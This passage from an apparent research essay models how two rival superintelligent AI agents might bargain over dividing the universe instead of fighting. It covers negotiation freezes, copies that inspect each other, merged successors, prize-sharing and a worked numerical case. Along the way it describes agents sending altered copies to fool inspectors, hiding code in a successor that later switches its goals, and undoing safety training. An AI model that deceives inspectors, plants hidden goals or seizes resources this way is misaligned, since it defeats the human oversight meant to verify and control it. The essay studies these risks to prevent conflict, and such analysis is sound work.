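Both sides would have to trust the referee completely, because anyone who secretly controlled it would control everything. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the referee could enforce only the narrow rules. If all the referees were identical, a single bug could affect every colony. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. With ten independent designs, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, that likelihood is about 10 percent. One rogue colony might be enough to cause a catastrophe everywhere. Forethought suggests delaying launches until people have thought carefully about the rules, but A and B would be within range of each other's weapons throughout the delay.

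### Time to negotiate

Patient agents would lose only about 0.02 percent of the reachable universe by spending a million years on negotiation and inspection. An agent that expects to get half the universe would gain from a thousand years of talks if they reduced its risk of elimination by just one in a million.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much shorter delay, before any superintelligence exists. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

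But time doesn't reduce either side's minimum share, and it can raise one of them. Suppose B grows during the talks, and A's chance of winning a war falls by one percentage point a year. Each year of talks would move about 1 percent of the universe from A to B. A would take 100 million years to lose that much to cosmic expansion. B would therefore have a strong reason to prolong the talks, and A to attack before they went any further.

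Long talks also leave more time for a mistaken attack, so even a small yearly risk would add up.

A and B would therefore have to freeze their industry and weapons while they negotiated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments similarly halt dangerous AI advances until development can continue without risks such as human extinction. A and B might end their freeze once both had safely dispersed.

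Each side would be tempted to cheat. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that AI progress could become fast enough for a country to break a slowdown agreement and overtake its rival before the rival found out. It still gives governments fairly good prospects, because spies would probably discover the cheating and the other country could respond. A and B have less room for error, because an eliminated side could not respond.

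Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, since most are in giant data centres and sales records would lead to the rest. At the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 percent would have equalled about 240,000 H100s. If one side secretly doubled that capacity every year while all other capacity stayed the same, its hidden sites would have more computing power than all the known ones combined after about six years. That growth would require new factories and power stations, which inspectors might notice.

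A freeze also locks in any existing inequality. According to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan in *AI 2040* would let many companies and countries nearly catch up to the frontier. That could make an agreement more attractive to those who are behind. But if A is ahead and lets B catch up, A's relative power declines, which gives A a reason to attack before the gap closes.

### Inspecting each other

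Capable agents might be expected to find some way to avoid a wasteful war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examine why they might fail. They call a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred, and they identify three main causes:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and has a reason to hide them. A may gamble that B will give in, and be wrong.
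- **Inability to commit.** Both sides would like to promise peace, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking the promise.
- **Miscoordination.** A peaceful agreement is available, but the two sides make incompatible demands and can't back down.

Fearon's account covers the first two but not miscoordination, because he assumes rivals will settle on a good agreement if one exists.

Some agents might not see conflict as a loss. A spiteful agent gains from its rival's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it didn't want. Clifton and colleagues think the pure forms are unlikely, but milder forms would still shrink the range of splits both sides would accept. Training could produce spite if it rewarded AIs for beating one another, since harming a rival would then be as useful as doing well. Developers could avoid such training.

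Sharing private information would help if A and B were heading for war only because both overrated their chances. But B may be unable to prove its strength without describing a secret weapon, and A could use the description to build a defence.

Clifton and colleagues suggest a way around this. A and B each make a copy of themselves, and the copies inspect each other. The copies then report only what the two sides need to bargain, such as "A would win 53 percent of the time", so A and B never see each other's secrets. In theory, an efficient agreement is always available to agents that can make binding promises and can reveal information on condition that the other side keeps to a deal.

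The hard part is proving that the copy is genuine. B could send a copy altered to look stronger or friendlier and keep the real version elsewhere. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty for governments, which would have to verify both that a rival's known AI systems were harmless and that it had no others. Even a system that passed inspection might not stay harmless, because anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training.

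Clifton and colleagues give three further reasons why inspection might fail:

- Making an agent easier to inspect takes time, and a rival that skips this work could get ahead.
- Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they are able to understand each other's code or design trustworthy successors.
- An agent's willingness to fight might be too complicated to summarise, so that the only way to learn it would be to run expensive simulations of many possible crises.

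The first two problems would be worst early on, while both agents are still on Earth. Inspection between people and an AI might be even harder. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that people would struggle to measure an AI's capabilities or interpret its workings, and that the two sides might analyse the same information differently.

### Merging goals

Perfect information wouldn't help if the minimum shares added up to more than 1. A and B would then need a way to make binding commitments.

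One idea is a "value handshake", in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the AIs' choice between trading and merging to the same choice between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each hides information. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies.

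Resource-linear agents couldn't divide the galaxies by averaging their goals. A successor that maximised a weighted sum, counting each of A's galaxies as 0.55 and each of B's as 0.45, would give every galaxy to A. With equal weights, it would give them all to whichever side could use them slightly more efficiently. The treaty would have to specify a division or a lottery instead. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) points out the broader difficulty that two AIs rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one.

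The handover is dangerous too. If A gives up its weapons first, B can keep its own and attack. A and B could reduce this risk by building the successor to serve only A if B failed to hand over its resources, and only B if A failed to. They could also transfer everything in small steps while watching each other. But either side might still hide weapons, or hide code in the successor that would later switch it to that side's goals.

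Binding promises can even cause a war. Suppose A commits itself to rejecting anything less than 60 percent of the universe, without knowing that B has just done the same. They then have to fight, though each might have accepted half. Clifton and colleagues suggest making such commitments conditional, so that if two clash, both sides move to another round of bargaining. They also warn that a modest improvement in the ability to commit could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats.

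### Sharing the prize

Another way to make winning less attractive is to guarantee the loser a share. In Tan's model of the AGI race, the shared catastrophe cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. If the follower gets a fraction *S* of the value of a safe system, leading is better than following by

(1 − 2*S*) × π*V* − *I*.

In the earlier example, *V* was 10, *I* was 1 and the chance of a safe system was 80 percent. The leader's advantage is 7 if the leader takes everything, 3 if the follower gets a quarter, and zero if the follower gets about 44 percent. With equal shares, neither side gains by deploying first, so both can wait until the system is safe enough to be worth deploying.

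Tan also calculates how large *S* must be for rivals to wait until the expected benefits to both of them outweigh the losses to both. A worse catastrophe requires more equal sharing. The follower needs 48.8 percent if each rival would lose 100 in the catastrophe, and 49.9 percent if each would lose 1,000.

Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with inspection, because inspection alone could set off a last-minute race to deploy. If inspection shows that neither side is close to deploying, both can relax. But if it shows that one side is, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

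If A eliminated B, though, B couldn't collect its share. Prize-sharing would work only if B's copies survived and could enforce the agreement, or if a trusted referee enforced it for them.

Resource-linear agents would also be less willing to share than governments. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that the United States should find it easy to promise others a share, because 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. A resource-linear agent would value the two equally.

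Forethought also suggests rules against grabbing resources in space. Governments could ban large claims, or require multilateral approval for them, perhaps starting when the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's. They could also require international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system. Without access to most of the Sun's energy, A would find it harder to turn a small lead on Earth into a huge one, so B would have less reason to attack preventively. But the rules could prevent both sides from dispersing, and a side that broke them could get far ahead.

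Forethought recommends making rules explicitly temporary when nobody knows enough to make good permanent ones. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. An expiry date could be dangerous between A and B, because a side that expected to do worse after that date would have a reason to attack before it.

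The division could be simple. *carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps of the Americas and people still disagreed about whether he had found a new continent. A and B could draw a line across the sky and each take the galaxies on one side. Galaxies are spread fairly evenly on the largest scales, so the halves would be nearly equal. If A and B also took 15 months to agree, they would lose about four galaxies.

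### Restraint by the stronger side

If B is going to become much stronger than A, B has to convince A that it will still respect the split. Patell and Guest examine several ways for a leading state to make such a promise credible. One is a deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word. The deposit has to be worth more than the state would gain by cheating, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that even a very large one may not be enough when the prize is overwhelming power.

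B would find this even harder. If it could gain a fifth of the universe by breaking the agreement, its deposit would have to be worth more than 4 billion galaxies. While B is still on Earth, its only asset worth that much is its own chance of reaching the galaxies. B might stake that chance by giving a third party the means to eliminate it, but A could then try to seize or copy them.

A state could also take steps that make it very difficult or impossible for it to threaten its rivals' survival later. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. For example, developers might build AI systems that can't or won't design decisive weapons. The systems would also have to refuse to help build successors that lack the same limits. But ordinary scientific research can lead to weapons too, so limits strict enough to reassure a rival might also block useful work.

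Patell and Guest note that such promises might not need to last forever, since a rival may expect to catch up. B would need to hold back only until both sides had dispersed and held secure claims to their shares.

### A worked case

Suppose A and B are equally strong. A war has a 10 percent chance of eliminating both. Otherwise, whoever strikes first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Striking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the reachable universe to each side, and neither will keep the peace for a smaller share. Two such shares add up to 1.26, more than there is to divide, so no split will hold.

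Joint inspection of launch sites and data centres would give the victim more warning, reducing the first striker's chance of winning from 70 to 60 percent. Better-protected retaliatory forces would raise the chance of mutual elimination from 10 to 25 percent.

| Measures | Least each side will accept | Total | Does a split exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.63 | 1.26 | No |
| Inspection only | 0.54 | 1.08 | No |
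| Retaliatory forces only | 0.525 | 1.05 | No |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes, from 45–55 to 55–45 |

Neither measure is enough by itself, but together they make a split possible. The peace can also survive some growth by B, because A would have no reason to attack preventively as long as B's chance of winning with a first strike stayed below about 73 percent. But A would still strike first if it came to think that B was more than 25 percent likely to attack.

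The measures would make a war worse if one still broke out. On average, the two agents would lose 25 percent of the universe in a war with the measures in place, compared with 10 percent without them. If war was otherwise certain, the measures would have to cut its probability to below 40 percent to reduce the agents' combined expected loss.

The split could also disappear when the agents start leaving Earth. If each agent launched a backup that could claim a fifth of the universe after a defeat, striking first would be worth 0.545, and the total for both sides would rise to 1.09. A referee that guaranteed each side half of the galaxies would bring the total back to 1. If the referee also took 1 percent of an attacker's galaxies, attacking would be worth 0.495, and both sides would do better keeping the peace.
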